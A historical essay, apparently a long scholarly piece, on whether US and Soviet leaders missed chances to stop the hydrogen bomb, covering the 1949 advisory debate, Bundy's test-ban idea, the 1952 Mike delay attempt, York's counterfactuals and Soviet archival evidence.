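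The other two members, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, used even stronger moral language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their proposal was more practical. They wanted Truman to tell the world that starting such a programme was wrong and to invite all nations to pledge not to develop or build the weapon. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because advanced work would require a test, which the United States could very probably detect from a distance. Fermi testified at the 1954 hearing that "one should try to outlaw the thing before it was born" (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002).

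Fermi and Rabi did not say what the United States should do if Stalin refused. York describes their renunciation and their pledge as only loosely connected. But in the part of the report that all eight approved, the members described the minority's commitment as conditional on the Soviet response. Galison and Bernstein also find that Fermi reluctantly concluded that America would have to build the weapon if the Soviets did.

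He had recommended work on the Super in 1944, opposed it on moral grounds late in 1945, and favoured it again from early 1947 until that October. Oppenheimer and Conant had also supported the work, with some doubts, until the Soviet test. The scientists' positions were therefore less fixed than the 1954 hearing made them look, and an official who had asked them for a compromise might well have got one.

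### Seven minutes with the president

The five commissioners split three to two against the Super. Lilienthal, who had led the consultants of 1946 and now chaired the commission, was in the majority. The commission's report to Truman, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, explained that the commissioners normally settled questions about new weapons themselves, after consulting the Defense Department, but that this one was too large for them. Truman received the report on 9 November. The advisory committee's views, including the idea of asking the Russians to renounce the weapon too, were attached as an appendix.

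Truman handed the question to Lilienthal, Acheson, who was now secretary of state, and Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense. Their first meeting was so stormy that Acheson afterwards met the other two separately. McMahon sent the president a 5,000-word case for the weapon, and Johnson passed on a paper from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. The chiefs did not want a crash programme, but they thought it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon when the United States did not. They also argued that American restraint would not stop anyone else from building it. Acheson had talked to Oppenheimer and Conant and could not understand why they expected the Russians to hold back.

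By 19 January 1950 Truman had decided that the chiefs' paper "made good sense". On 31 January his three advisers brought him a two-page recommendation to go ahead. Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard the story from Acheson, wrote that Truman asked whether the Russians could do it. Everyone nodded, and Truman said that in that case there was no choice. The meeting took seven minutes, and Truman did not read the supporting analysis.

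Truman had wanted to decide before a public debate began, and secrecy kept most of the people who could have helped out of the discussion. George Kennan, the State Department's senior planner, advised on the question without knowing how many atomic bombs the United States had. Truman's naval aide had suggested a working staff that included Kennan, Oppenheimer and Conant, but the agencies supplied their own men. There is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to explain their idea, and they did not press it. A reviewer of Bundy's later book, also in The New York Review of Books, noted that both opponents and supporters of the weapon disregarded the pledge.

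### Bundy's test ban

In 1982 Bundy turned the idea into something closer to a treaty. He suggested that the United States could have proposed that neither country carry out a thermonuclear explosion large enough for its products to enter the international atmosphere. His argument has four steps:

- No government can be sure that it has a hydrogen bomb until it has tested one.
- Other countries can detect such a test from outside the borders of the country that carries it out.
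- Each side can therefore check a ban on tests without sending inspectors to the other.
- The ban has to come before the first test, because afterwards one side already has the weapon.

Bundy took the idea that a test was necessary from the committee, which had written that only a real explosion would add much to its confidence in a design and that many tests might be needed. The committee was right that a test was necessary but overestimated how many it would take. Mike, the first American two-stage device, worked on the first attempt, although it followed a smaller experiment in 1951 that Teller compared to a pilot plant. The first Soviet two-stage bomb also worked the first time. A government that wanted to cheat could therefore have prepared quietly and broken the ban only once, at the end.

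The evidence that a hydrogen bomb test could be detected was strong by the standards of 1949. American aircraft had picked up radioactive debris within days of the first Soviet atomic test, and a hydrogen bomb test would have been far easier to detect.

A test ban was politically attractive because, unlike the American plan of 1946, it would have put no foreign inspectors in Soviet mines and factories. Bundy also saw that the ban offered Truman a different answer to his question about the Russians. Without a way to check on them, Truman could only conclude that the United States had to build the bomb too.

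Bundy's ban would have let both countries continue theoretical work, which would have given Strauss and Teller part of what they wanted. Fermi and Rabi had proposed a pledge not to develop the weapon at all, which nobody could have verified until a test was close. Bundy called the difference between the two proposals a matter of "analysis and draftsmanship", but his version was a bigger improvement than that suggests, because a treaty that forbids only what outsiders can see leaves much less room for secret cheating.

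The ban would have been hard to draft, however. Taken literally, Bundy's wording forbids the booster, since its explosion involves some fusion. Yet all eight members of the committee, including Fermi and Rabi, had strongly supported testing it, and the United States did so in 1951. A treaty that allowed boosters would have needed some other limit, perhaps on a bomb's total yield or on the share of its energy from fusion. Sakharov's layer cake would have been hard to judge under either rule, because Moscow could have quoted the American experts who classed it as an improved fission bomb.

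Bundy blamed Truman for leaving it to others to understand the question, and thought a president should have demanded a better choice than racing ahead or falling behind. He still thought Truman was right to prefer building the weapon to renouncing it unilaterally. Bundy did not think a better inquiry would necessarily have produced his proposal, or that an accepted ban would have lasted for ever, and he left open whether Stalin would have agreed to one.

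He also blamed Oppenheimer, though reluctantly. On 21 October Oppenheimer thought exploring the Super was unavoidable, but less than ten days later he opposed any development. Bundy suspected that disgust at the lobbying of Teller, Lawrence and Strauss had pushed him into a position that was hard to defend and had kept him from seeing a compromise. This is plausible but speculative. Oppenheimer may simply have thought a compromise hopeless, since he had warned that autumn about plans looser than the American one of 1946.

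### The attempt to delay the Mike test

The next opportunity came in 1952, when Bush and Oppenheimer tried to stop or postpone the first full test. By then Teller and Ulam had found a workable design, and the Atomic Energy Commission was preparing to explode Mike on 1 November. Bundy, in his 1982 essay, credits Bush alone with seeing that the last chance would end with the test. Bush took the argument to Acheson in person. Rhodes recounts in *Dark Sun* that Bush also thought it improper to test days before a presidential election. Truman was not running, and his successor would inherit a more dangerous world without any say in it.

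Bush also worked through a panel that Acheson had set up in April 1952 to advise on disarmament. Oppenheimer chaired it, and its other members were Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the CIA, and two former State Department officials, John Dickey and Joseph Johnson. Bundy was its secretary, and on 3 July he sent Dulles the minutes of the June meeting, as Bundy's *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles* (1952) records. In May the members had agreed to propose postponing the test. Around the beginning of September they gave Acheson a paper on its timing, which made several arguments:

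- A successful test would prove that a hydrogen bomb was possible and make the Russians work harder on their own.
- Soviet scientists might learn something about the design from the fallout.
- Hydrogen bombs would help the Soviet Union more than the United States, because the Western allies had more large cities to lose and the Russians could make better use of their small supply of plutonium and uranium.
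- Both governments could check a mutual ban on such tests without inspectors.
- The United States had enough atomic bombs to take the risk of waiting.

Postponing the test also would not have weakened the forces that the United States already had. Mike was not a usable weapon, and officials expected to need eighteen months after a successful test to put hydrogen bombs in the stockpile.

Paul Nitze, who had succeeded Kennan as the State Department's chief planner, made the main case against the panel. He knew its thinking because he had attended its meeting on 6 May, according to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952). Nitze expected the Russians to use a ban to catch up and then break it with a test of their own. He also doubted that the United States could always detect violations from outside, and was sure Moscow would never admit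 inspectors if they became necessary. He hoped an American lead in hydrogen bombs might frighten the Russians into disarmament.

Nitze's last argument was weak, because four years of atomic monopoly had made Stalin more stubborn. His fear that the Russians would exploit the ban was more serious. If, as the panel reasoned, hydrogen bombs suited a country with little plutonium and fewer exposed cities, a ban would also have denied Stalin the weapon that did most to offset the American advantage in numbers. That should have made the ban attractive to Washington, but it was also Stalin's most likely reason to refuse.

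The panel had little support. The Defense Department wanted to intensify the thermonuclear program that year. In *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, Foster, the acting secretary of defense, called recent progress so significant that the government should re-examine the scale of its effort. In October Acheson and Robert Lovett, the secretary of defense, dismissed the panel's proposal at the National Security Council, and Truman never saw it. Lovett also suggested destroying the papers about it.

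A separate suggestion to wait a couple of weeks, until after the election, did reach Truman. He would not order a delay himself, but he let it be known that he would accept one for technical reasons. A member of the Atomic Energy Commission flew to the Pacific to look for such reasons. The weather favoured the original date, and the test went ahead.

Bernstein's article on the 1952 effort describes a panel with almost no allies. Some of the weapon's 1949 opponents had left the government, and others now supported it. Bernstein has little doubt that Truman would have rejected the proposal if he had seen it. If so, 1952 fails the most basic test of a missed opportunity, because the leaders of the time would not have chosen the course. Bush was right that 1952 was the last chance, but the better one came in 1949, when Truman had not yet committed himself, the weapon had no successful design,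 and a majority of the commissioners opposed it.

Rhodes judges the earlier decision more harshly than Bundy does. He writes in his essay that "Washington panicked", and he describes the scientists and the government as going separate ways after the war. There was certainly some panic. Truman was furious when two newspaper columnists wrote about the secret debate, and their stories made him want a quicker decision. But the Joint Chiefs gave a sober reason for going ahead, which even Bundy found persuasive. Rhodes's division between scientists and government is also too neat for 1949. Teller, Lawrence and Alvarez were scientists who supported the weapon, and three of the five government commissioners opposed it.

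### York's alternative worlds

York asked how dangerous it would have been if the United States had followed the advice of Oppenheimer's committee and the Soviet Union had not. His answer can be checked step by step.

York supposed that in January 1950 Truman declined to develop the Super but carried on with fission bombs and boosters. The Russians would have worked as they did and tested the layer cake in August 1953. By then the Americans would have had their 500-kiloton fission bomb, which they tested in November 1952, so the Soviet test would have let Moscow catch up but not take the lead. American analysts would also have seen from the debris that fusion had contributed to the explosion. He had no doubt that Washington would then have launched a crash programme, with broader support than the real programme had.

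York used the actual programme to estimate when an American programme begun in August 1953 would have succeeded. Truman's orders of early 1950 had led to the Mike test in a little under three years, and the same interval from August 1953 would have ended in April 1956. York thought the Americans would probably have been quicker, perhaps succeeding as early as September 1955, because theoretical work would have continued in the meantime, the booster test of 1951 would have provided data on fusion, and computers had improved a great deal.

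He then allowed for two possible Soviet dates:

| | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 500-kiloton fission bomb | November 1952 | By November 1952 | By November 1952 |
| Soviet layer cake | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First American superbomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
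| First Soviet superbomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

In the worst plausible case, the Americans would have been between two months ahead and five months behind. York did not think this mattered, because a country usually needs several years after its first test to build a large stock of weapons, and American factories could produce more. In the more probable case, the Russians would have taken longer, because without the Mike test they would not have known that a much better design existed. They would have got their own superbomb only after an American test had shown them this.

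York also described a better outcome than either of these. If nobody had looked hard for the Teller–Ulam idea, it might have stayed undiscovered until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, and they might have agreed to do without the weapon. York admitted that the odds were poor, but he thought the benefit to mankind would have been large enough to justify a small risk.

York shows that the United States could probably have waited three years without falling dangerously behind, and that the race would have slowed in the meantime. His argument is much weaker as evidence that anyone would have used the time to stop the race, since both of the worlds in the table still have hydrogen bombs on each side by 1958.

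York suggested that Mike's fallout might have given the Russians useful information, as Oppenheimer's panel had feared, but historians now think that Soviet equipment was probably not good enough for them to learn much from it. Knowing that the Americans had succeeded may still have spurred the Soviets, but how much this mattered depends on how far their designers had already gone by themselves.

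Strauss believed that a country that waited to build the bomb would have been at Moscow's mercy, because the Russians would not have given it time to catch up. Bundy called this almost certainly nonsense. He accepted York's technical case but thought it failed politically. If a president had unilaterally renounced the weapon and the Soviet Union had then appeared to make a breakthrough, he would have suffered very heavy political damage. York's own scenario supports this objection, since in it a Soviet test leaves the two sides level and Washington still responds with a larger programme than Truman's.

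York's assumption of steady American restraint is even harder to accept given the pressure of the Korean War, which his scheme leaves out. Holloway describes how Stalin told the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, on 30 January 1950 that he was now ready to help him attack the South. Truman announced his decision on the hydrogen bomb the next day. The war began in June, and American defence spending tripled between 1950 and 1953. A president who had turned down the hydrogen bomb in January would have had to turn it down again that summer, and once more when Chinese troops entered the war.

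Bundy's ban would also have had to survive the Korean War. It would have been easier to defend at home because it bound the Russians too, but any senator could have asked why the United States was keeping an agreement with a government that was arming its enemy in Korea. The best argument for keeping the ban would have been that American theorists could continue their work, so a Soviet breach would not have caught the country unprepared.

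York's dates can be used to estimate how far such a breach would have set the United States back. Suppose Stalin had signed a ban in 1950 and his successors had broken it with the layer cake in August 1953. The Americans would then have started their crash programme and been, at worst, a few months behind in 1956. But if the treaty had tolerated the layer cake as a kind of booster, they might have waited until the real Soviet superbomb of November 1955. Adding York's interval of 25 to 32 months puts the first American superbomb between December 1957 and July 1958, more than two years after the Soviet one. The length of the delay would therefore have depended on how the diplomats had defined a thermonuclear test. Even the longer delay would not have been the disaster that Strauss imagined, because the United States would still have had a very large stock of fission bombs, but any president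 would have found it hard to explain to the public.

### The test ban of 1963

Bundy's best evidence that a ban could work without inspectors was the 1963 treaty in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each government relied on its own instruments to check on the others. When Bundy wrote, the treaty had been in force for almost twenty years. It showed that Moscow would sign a limit that did not require foreign inspectors on its territory, and that an American president could get one through the Senate.

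The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty required much less than a ban on testing hydrogen bombs would have in 1950. By 1963 both the United States and the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs, and the treaty let them keep improving these weapons through underground tests, so neither had to give up a weapon it wanted. The Soviet leader was also now Khrushchev rather than Stalin, and he had just been through the Cuban missile crisis.

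In an earlier pause, the three governments had stopped testing by informal agreement in 1958. The Soviet Union ended it in September 1961 with a large series of tests that it had prepared in secret, which was close to what Nitze had predicted in 1952. The Americans knew about the tests at once, as Fermi and Rabi would have expected, and were able to resume their own within weeks because they already had the weapons. In 1950 they would have relied on theoretical studies and a head start in fission bombs to cover the two or three years that York thought they would need.

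## How the Soviet hydrogen bomb was decided

York and Bundy had to guess what Soviet designers were doing while Washington debated the Super. German Goncharov supplied much of the answer in 1996, when he published a chronology based on papers from the Russian Presidential Archive. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, called it the most detailed account yet of how the first Soviet thermonuclear weapons were developed. Foreign scholars could not see the files Goncharov used. He had also helped design the two-stage bomb of 1955 and was proud of it, so his dates deserve more trust than his judgments.

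### Reports from America

The Soviet physicist Yakov Frenkel thought of the hydrogen bomb independently. On 22 September 1945 he suggested to Kurchatov that the heat of a fission bomb could make light nuclei fuse, not knowing that Kurchatov was already receiving intelligence on similar American work. One report that month described the design Teller had favoured since 1942, in which a fission bomb would start fusion at one end of a long cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Soviet designers later called their own version the Tube.

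Very little work on the idea followed. In December 1945 Zeldovich presented a study of it to the project's technical council, which ordered only some measurements. From June 1946 he supervised a few theorists in Moscow who worked on the Tube, but he gave most of his attention to the fission bomb.

Fuchs, who had by then returned to England, changed this on 13 March 1948, when he met the Soviet intelligence officer Aleksandr Feklisov in London and gave him a detailed description of the Tube-like American design and of a device for igniting it. A Russian translation reached Stalin, Molotov and Beria on 20 April. Three days later Beria told Vannikov, Kurchatov and Khariton to analyse the papers, and they sent him their proposals on 5 May.

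The leaders wrongly took the papers as evidence that the Americans were making great progress. Fuchs had described the state of the work in 1946, the United States had no crash programme in 1948, and the design did not work. Bethe wrote in 1952 that if the Russians had built on what Fuchs gave them, they must have failed in the same way. The first Soviet decrees on the hydrogen bomb were therefore a response to an American effort that Soviet leaders had mostly imagined.

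### The layer cake

The Council of Ministers adopted two resolutions on 10 June 1948. In one, it ordered the weapons laboratory at Sarov to find out by 1 June 1949 whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. In the other, it gave the Physics Institute in Moscow 48 hours to set up a theory group under Igor Tamm, and ordered a separate room for one of the group's members, the 27-year-old Sakharov. Goncharov points out that the government was asking scientists only to check existing data, not to build a bomb.

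Tamm's group had the job of checking the calculations on the Tube, but its members could not see Fuchs's papers. In September and October 1948 Sakharov thought of a different design, the layer cake. Vitaly Ginzburg, another member, soon improved it by proposing a solid compound of deuterium and a light form of lithium as the fuel, in place of deuterium itself. Mike still used liquid deuterium four years later, and its refrigeration equipment was one reason it could not serve as a weapon.

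Secrecy slowed the work. In March 1949 Khariton asked Beria to let Tamm see the stolen figures on how readily deuterium fuses with tritium. Officials refused because they did not want to show intelligence documents to "extra" people. Instead, on 27 April they sent Tamm the numbers without saying where they came from. An American journal had published similar figures twelve days earlier.

The Soviet Union had a promising design of its own more than a year before Truman's decision. It came from a group that Stalin's government had created because of Fuchs's papers, although the group did not use his design.

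### Eight months without a decision

From 4 to 9 June 1949 the designers met at Sarov to review both designs. They adopted a research plan for the next two years and recommended how to organise the work. Beria did not act on the recommendations.

Holloway's explanation, in the Nuclear Museum interview, is that Beria was preoccupied with the coming test of the fission bomb. This accounts for the summer but is less convincing for the five months after the test of 29 August, which had succeeded, when the American dispute over the Super was reaching the newspapers. Research continued, and in December the head of the laboratory ordered more theorists to join it, but Beria, who controlled the money and the factories, made no new decision.

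Truman's announcement of 31 January 1950 prompted the Soviet leadership to act. The Special Committee discussed the hydrogen bomb within four days, and Beria asked Kurchatov and others for draft decrees. According to Holloway's summary of the covering letter, Beria told Stalin that the enemy seemed about to acquire a very powerful new weapon. He argued that it would be difficult and expensive to build, but that the Soviet Union needed one because the Americans would have one. Stalin received the drafts around 24 February and signed them straight away.

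The main decree, dated 26 February, called for a layer cake yielding one megaton and weighing up to five tons. The laboratory was to test a smaller model in June 1952 and finish the full bomb in 1954, while work on the Tube continued. A second decree organised tritium production. Later that year the government ordered production of the lithium fuel and construction of a special reactor to make more tritium. Until then the Soviet hydrogen bomb project had required little more than the time of some theorists.

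Goncharov, in *The Race Accelerates*, stresses that the government decided to develop the weapon only after Truman had announced his own decision. The same record also supports people who think Stalin would have gone ahead regardless:

| American event | What Moscow did next | What was already under way |
|---|---|---|
| Fuchs's papers, March 1948 | Ordered a feasibility study in June | Zeldovich's small group, since 1946 |
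| Truman's announcement, January 1950 | Ordered a bomb in February | The layer cake design and the research plan of June 1949 |
| Mike test, November 1952 | Beria demanded every effort in December | Preparations to test a layer cake in March 1953 |
| Bravo test, March 1954 | Designers found the two-stage method in March or April | A search for a two-stage design, since 1952 |

Historians who believe in the missed opportunity can cite the middle column, and sceptics the right-hand one. Holloway leans towards the first view. He told the Nuclear Museum that the race had "a very strong mimetic quality", especially on the Soviet side, which usually followed. Goncharov's emphasis is similar, but as a Soviet weapons designer he had an obvious reason to present his country's work as a response.

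The people who urged Truman to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb argued that the Soviet Union might already be in the lead, though the United States had no information about the Soviet thermonuclear programme until the test of August 1953. In fact, in January 1950 the Soviet Union had a clever idea for a hydrogen bomb but no order to build one. The Joint Chiefs were right, however, that American restraint would not have stopped Soviet research, which had been going on for years without any known opposition in Moscow. Holloway finds no sign that Soviet scientists shared the moral objections of Oppenheimer's committee until after the test of November 1955.

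### Sakharov's judgment

Sceptics most often quote the memoirs Sakharov wrote during his internal exile in the 1980s. He thought that Stalin and Beria already understood what the weapon could do and that nothing would have dissuaded them from building it. In his view, they would have seen an American decision to hold back as a trick or as stupidity, and would have continued either way.

Sakharov had good reason to be fair. By then he was the best-known opponent of the Soviet government and did not want to excuse it, but he did not admire the American opponents of the bomb either. His view of how Stalin would have interpreted restraint also fits how Stalin acted in 1945, when he treated firmness as the only safe response to American pressure.

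But Sakharov did not witness the decision. In January 1950 he was 28, had not yet moved to Sarov, and knew the government's intentions only from the tasks it set him. He ranked far below Stalin and Beria. Reed and Kramish (1996), two Americans with long experience of nuclear weapons work, describe those two as the royalty of the Soviet world, whose permission everyone else needed to act.

Sakharov's memoirs show how much he was not told. Although he had worked beside Zeldovich for years, he wrote that he had only recently come to suspect that Zeldovich's design was based on intelligence, and that he could not prove it. In 1987 he added a note saying that a 1979 article by Holloway had confirmed the suspicion. He also recalled his shame at having proposed a giant nuclear torpedo to attack ports. According to the American Institute of Physics' *More on Sakharov's World as a Weapons Maker*,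 the idea was not his, and Stalin had endorsed it in 1952.

Sakharov's claim that nothing would have dissuaded the leaders can be tested against the documents. They did order work on the weapon in 1948, but Beria then left the designers' recommendations untouched for almost eight months, which is hard to reconcile with a government already set on building it at any cost. His claim that they would have seen American restraint as trickery or stupidity remains plausible, but it concerns a decision by the United States alone to give up the weapon. He was not describing Stalin's likely response to a treaty that bound both sides, and he later supported the test ban of 1963.

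### What Mike told Moscow

York thought that the Mike test had spurred the Russians and that its fallout might have helped them. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, went much further, arguing that the debris had revealed to Moscow the key to the Teller–Ulam design, the enormous compression of the fusion fuel. If so, the people who insisted on an early test had given away more than Fuchs had.

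Bethe gave Hirsch and Mathews strong support. He told them that competent scientists could have drawn this conclusion from the debris, and he agreed that three years, the interval between Mike and the first Soviet two-stage test, was about what the Russians would have needed to do so and build a bomb. Hirsch and Mathews added that the British had learned the key from debris of the 1955 Soviet test that the Americans had given them.

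Other veterans disagreed. According to Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*, Carson Mark, who succeeded Bethe as head of theory at Los Alamos, doubted that the Russians could have deduced the design from the debris, and Teller thought Sakharov could have invented the device unaided. *The Radioactive Signature of the Hydrogen Bomb* (De Geer, 1991) argues that compression could not have been the whole secret, because anyone interested could have inferred it from scientific papers on the Mike debris published by 1955 or 1962, yet the design remained a mystery to outsiders for many more years. De Geer, who worked for the Swedish defence research establishment, thought that other traces in the debris would have been more revealing and did not doubt that fallout had helped the weapon to spread.

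The Soviet documents suggest that no Soviet laboratory had the chance to learn what a good laboratory could have learned from Mike's debris. Holloway says that Moscow was not sure Mike had been a thermonuclear test. After Stalin's death, officials told the new prime minister, Georgy Malenkov, that they thought it had been one, or had at least included some fusion, but they gave no yield. Soviet aircraft began collecting debris over the Soviet Union and China in time for the American tests of 1954. Even then, Holloway finds, scientists could tell that the explosions were thermonuclear but did not work out the design from the samples.

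The designers' own papers also suggest that they did not learn the secret from the fallout. In January 1954, fourteen months after Mike, Zeldovich and Sakharov still did not realise that radiation could provide the compression, which they would presumably have known if the fallout had revealed it. In November 1955, just before the test of the Soviet two-stage bomb, Kurchatov, Khariton and two senior officials wrote to the leadership that they did not know whether the Americans used the same principle. They thought it likely, but only because of the size of the American explosions. *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov, 1996) addressed the fallout theory after a Soviet physics journal had printed it in translation. Khariton readily admitted that the first Soviet fission bomb was a copy, but he always insisted that the hydrogen bomb was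 not.

Mike did make Beria impatient. On 2 December 1952 he sent Kurchatov to Sarov to tell the designers that they must "marshal every effort". But the government had decided a year earlier to test the layer cake in March 1953, and the test took place in August, five months late. If Mike had any effect on the Soviet timetable, it was too small to make up for the delays.

### How the designers found the two-stage bomb

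The layer cake worked, with a yield at the top of the range the designers had predicted. They expected to enlarge it, and Sakharov promised the government a much more powerful single-stage bomb, which it ordered in November 1953. Building it proved harder than he had thought. A month after the order, the laboratory gave up on the Tube because calculations showed that the deuterium would not keep burning.

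With one design abandoned and the other in trouble, the designers returned to an idea that Sakharov had mentioned in January 1949, compressing the layer cake with a separate fission bomb. Their colleague Viktor Davidenko had been urging them to take it seriously since 1952. On 14 January 1954 Zeldovich and Sakharov sent Khariton a sketch with a fission bomb at one end of a heavy case and a layer cake at the other. They expected hot gases to compress the layer cake and doubted that this would work. In March or April they realized that radiation could compress it instead. They tested a bomb successfully about twenty months later.

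The Bravo test took place on 1 March, in the middle of this. Goncharov thinks it convinced Soviet designers that an effective method existed and that neither of their old designs could explain the test. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, by a biographer of Sakharov, objects that no document shows anyone in the project in 1954 comparing Bravo's yield with the layer cake's. The letter of November 1955 shows that they had made the comparison by then, but not when they made it.

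The same article describes three explanations of the radiation idea, which matter for the question of restraint:

- Goncharov suspects that the clue came from Fuchs's papers of 1948. They proposed using radiation to ignite the Tube, but the designers had put that method aside as a complicated backup.
- Thomas Reed, an American weapons designer, suspects a new act of espionage in 1954.
- The article's author thinks Sakharov worked it out for himself, as Teller had, and that Zeldovich then recognised it from Fuchs's papers.

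On the first and third explanations, the Soviet Union already had what it needed by 1950, either in its files or among its physicists, so American restraint after that date could have removed only the stimulus of the Bravo test. Reed's theory is the only one that would make American work essential, because it depends on a spy stealing the American design. It is also the weakest, since no document supports it. Wellerstein and Geist note that the Russian security services have never claimed it, though they would have enjoyed taking the credit away from the dissident Sakharov.

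### York's dates again

In York's alternative worlds, the United States declined to build the Super in 1950, but the Soviet Union still tested its layer cake in August 1953, as it actually did. Newer evidence suggests that this was too pessimistic. The decree that set the Soviet timetable was a response to the American decision and would probably have come later without it.

We can only guess how much later Stalin would have signed. The designers were pressing him to, and the Korean War would have given him another reason. If he had signed in February 1951, a year later than he did, and the work had taken as long as it really took, the layer cake test would have come in August 1954 and the two-stage test in November 1956. York thought an American crash programme would have needed 25 to 32 months from the layer cake test, which would put the American two-stage test between September 1956 and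 April 1957. The gap between the two countries would have been the same as in York's worst plausible case, with everything a year later. The world's first two-stage explosion would have come almost four years after the actual date of Mike.

York also assumed that the Russians would have taken until 1957 or 1958 if no American test had shown them that a better design existed. He was right to look for a stimulus, but he chose Mike, and Bravo had more influence. Without either test, Soviet designers would still have reached the dead ends of late 1953, and they had most of the two-stage design on paper six weeks before Bravo. They might have needed some extra months, or even a year or two, to find the last step, but it is hard to believe that they would have waited for the Americans.

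York also did not consider that, without the two-stage bomb, the Soviet Union could have had a few megaton weapons while the Americans had none. He considered the layer cake roughly equal to the largest American fission bomb, which yielded 500 kilotons. But Wellerstein and Geist report that by August 1955 Soviet designers had a larger single-stage version ready to test, with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons. By the usual rule for blast damage, it would have destroyed a little over twice the area that the American bomb could. Goncharov thinks the design had little future, and the government never tested it because the two-stage bomb was so much better and used about a quarter of the nuclear material. Had the Soviet Union alone had megaton weapons, this would have frightened Washington more than it endangered the United States, which had far more bombs.

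Unilateral American restraint would therefore probably have delayed the Soviet hydrogen bomb, perhaps by a year, and the first two-stage weapon in any country by rather longer. It would not have prevented the Soviet programme, because the layer cake design was too promising. By July 1950 the laboratory's council was arguing that even a fission bomb of several hundred kilotons could not replace it, since fusion offered almost unlimited explosive power.

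### What a test ban would have changed

A ban of the kind Bundy proposed would instead have acted late in the work, by forbidding the test explosions the designers relied on. It would not have stopped the theorists or the factories, so it might not have delayed the start of Soviet work at all.

The 1953 layer cake test contributed a great deal to the Soviet two-stage bomb. The bomb's second stage was close to a layer cake without its chemical explosives, and the test had shown that the designers' calculations could be trusted. If a treaty had forbidden the test and Moscow had complied, a government that later wanted to cheat would have had to go straight to a two-stage bomb without having tried either the fuel or the method. It might have succeeded, but it could not have been confident of success. A treaty that allowed the layer cake test would not have created this uncertainty.

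Stalin would also have had little to give up at the beginning. Between the designers' meeting in June 1949 and the decrees of February 1950, the Soviet hydrogen bomb consisted of some reports, two theory groups and a research plan, with no plants to close and no order to revoke. A test ban would have required the least sacrifice from him in the same months when Oppenheimer's committee was meeting and Truman was making up his mind. This is the best argument from Soviet evidence for a missed opportunity in 1949, but it shows only that Stalin would have lost little by agreeing. No known document shows Stalin or Beria considering a limit on hydrogen bombs, and a ban would have left the United States with its large lead in fission bombs.

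The Soviet papers also show that the Soviet Union could not detect American tests, a difficulty Bundy overlooked. His ban depended on each side being able to detect the other's tests. Soviet officials heard within a month that the Americans had tested something in the Pacific, but months later they were still unsure whether the largest explosion in history up to then had been thermonuclear. Under such a ban in 1950, Stalin would have had to rely on spies, newspapers and American good faith, while American aircraft checked on him. Washington could have eased this difficulty by inviting Soviet observers to its tests, as it had at Bikini in 1946.

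## Whether Stalin's death opened the way to limits

Every proposal up to 1952 needed Stalin's consent. He died on 5 March 1953, six weeks after Dwight Eisenhower became president, and some historians think a better chance to limit nuclear weapons came then. They argue that Stalin's successors soon realised a nuclear war would destroy their own country, which gave them a reason to accept limits that he had not had. They also argue that the American government did not try to find out whether the new leaders would act on it. There is good evidence that these leaders were frightened, but it is much harder to show that fear made them willing to give anything up.

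### What the new leaders learned

Four men dominated the new government: Beria, Molotov, Malenkov (now prime minister) and Khrushchev (who soon led the Communist Party). They moved quickly to correct some of Stalin's most damaging mistakes. Vojtech Mastny, in *Promarněné příležitosti po Stalinově smrti?*, a Czech article about wasted opportunities after Stalin's death, lists their moves, none of which concerned nuclear weapons. They ended the war in Korea, mended relations with Yugoslavia, gave up claims to Turkish territory and restored diplomatic relations with Greece and Israel. They also sought a German peace treaty that would keep Germany out of the Western alliance.

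Stalin's successors learned some of what they knew about nuclear weapons from the American press. *MAD, not Marx* (Craig and Radchenko, 2018), a study based on recently declassified Soviet records, shows that in May 1953 the news agency TASS circulated an article from *Look* magazine on what a hydrogen bomb could do. The article claimed that even a bomb dropped in the middle of the Pacific would send radiation drifting towards the United States and kill millions. Soviet officials classified their version top secret and sent it to 23 leaders, with Malenkov first on the list. In July Malenkov ordered a study of how to protect the population, and in August he received a report on the damage from the layer-cake test.

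Khrushchev had his first full briefing on nuclear weapons in September 1953, when he became first secretary of the party. According to PBS's *Russian Politicians, Officials and Administrators*, he later said that he "couldn't sleep for several days", until he became convinced that "we could never possibly use these weapons".

The most alarming warning came from inside the bomb project, in an article that Kurchatov and three other senior scientists drafted in March 1954. Smirnov and the historian Vladislav Zubok describe it in the Wilson Center's bulletin. The scientists wrote that there was practically no defence against hydrogen bombs and that a war would devastate every country that fought it. They thought that about a hundred such bombs would be enough to make life impossible on Earth. This estimate was much too pessimistic, but the politicians had no better one. The scientists called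 for a complete ban on the military use of atomic energy.

Vyacheslav Malyshev, the minister in charge of making the bombs, had helped write the article. On 1 April he sent it to Khrushchev, with copies to Malenkov and Molotov, and suggested that well-known scientists from other fields sign it. According to a book by Khrushchev's son, which Craig and Radchenko cite, Khrushchev telephoned Kurchatov, who told him that the article understated the danger.

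By then Malenkov had already said publicly, in an election speech on 12 March 1954, that a new world war fought with modern weapons "means the end of world civilization". The Bravo test had taken place eleven days earlier, and the day before the speech the world learned that its fallout had forced the Americans to evacuate people from nearby islands. Smirnov and Zubok suspect that Malenkov knew what the physicists were going to say. But the physicists did not finish their draft until the end of the month, and Malenkov had been reading other reports for almost a year. He may have reached the idea without them, as Churchill did. Holloway notes that three days before the speech, Churchill wrote to Eisenhower that four or five of the latest hydrogen bombs would obliterate several million people in London.

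### Malenkov's retreat

No Soviet leader had said anything like this before. Party doctrine held that a third world war would destroy capitalism and leave socialism victorious, but the party could not promise victory if both sides were going to perish. In an election speech the same day, Anastas Mikoyan, another senior minister, repeated the usual line that Soviet nuclear weapons deterred aggressors, so Malenkov was evidently not announcing an agreed policy.

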